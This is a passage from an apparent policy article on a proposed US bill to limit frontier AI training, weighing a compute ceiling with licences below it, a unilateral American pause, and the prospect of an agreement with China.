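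As long as frontier training needs large sites, a ban above a set ceiling with licences below it looks easier to enforce than either a ban or a licence alone. The Sanders–Casar bill already has the main parts of such a system, but it would need to add a numerical ceiling and narrow its list of forbidden traits so that companies below the ceiling could obtain a licence.

None of these rules would bind developers abroad. Casar said some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, and Khanna has called for one with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Until there is an agreement, an American ceiling would limit American developers while Chinese developers continued, although chip export controls could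 slow the Chinese developers.
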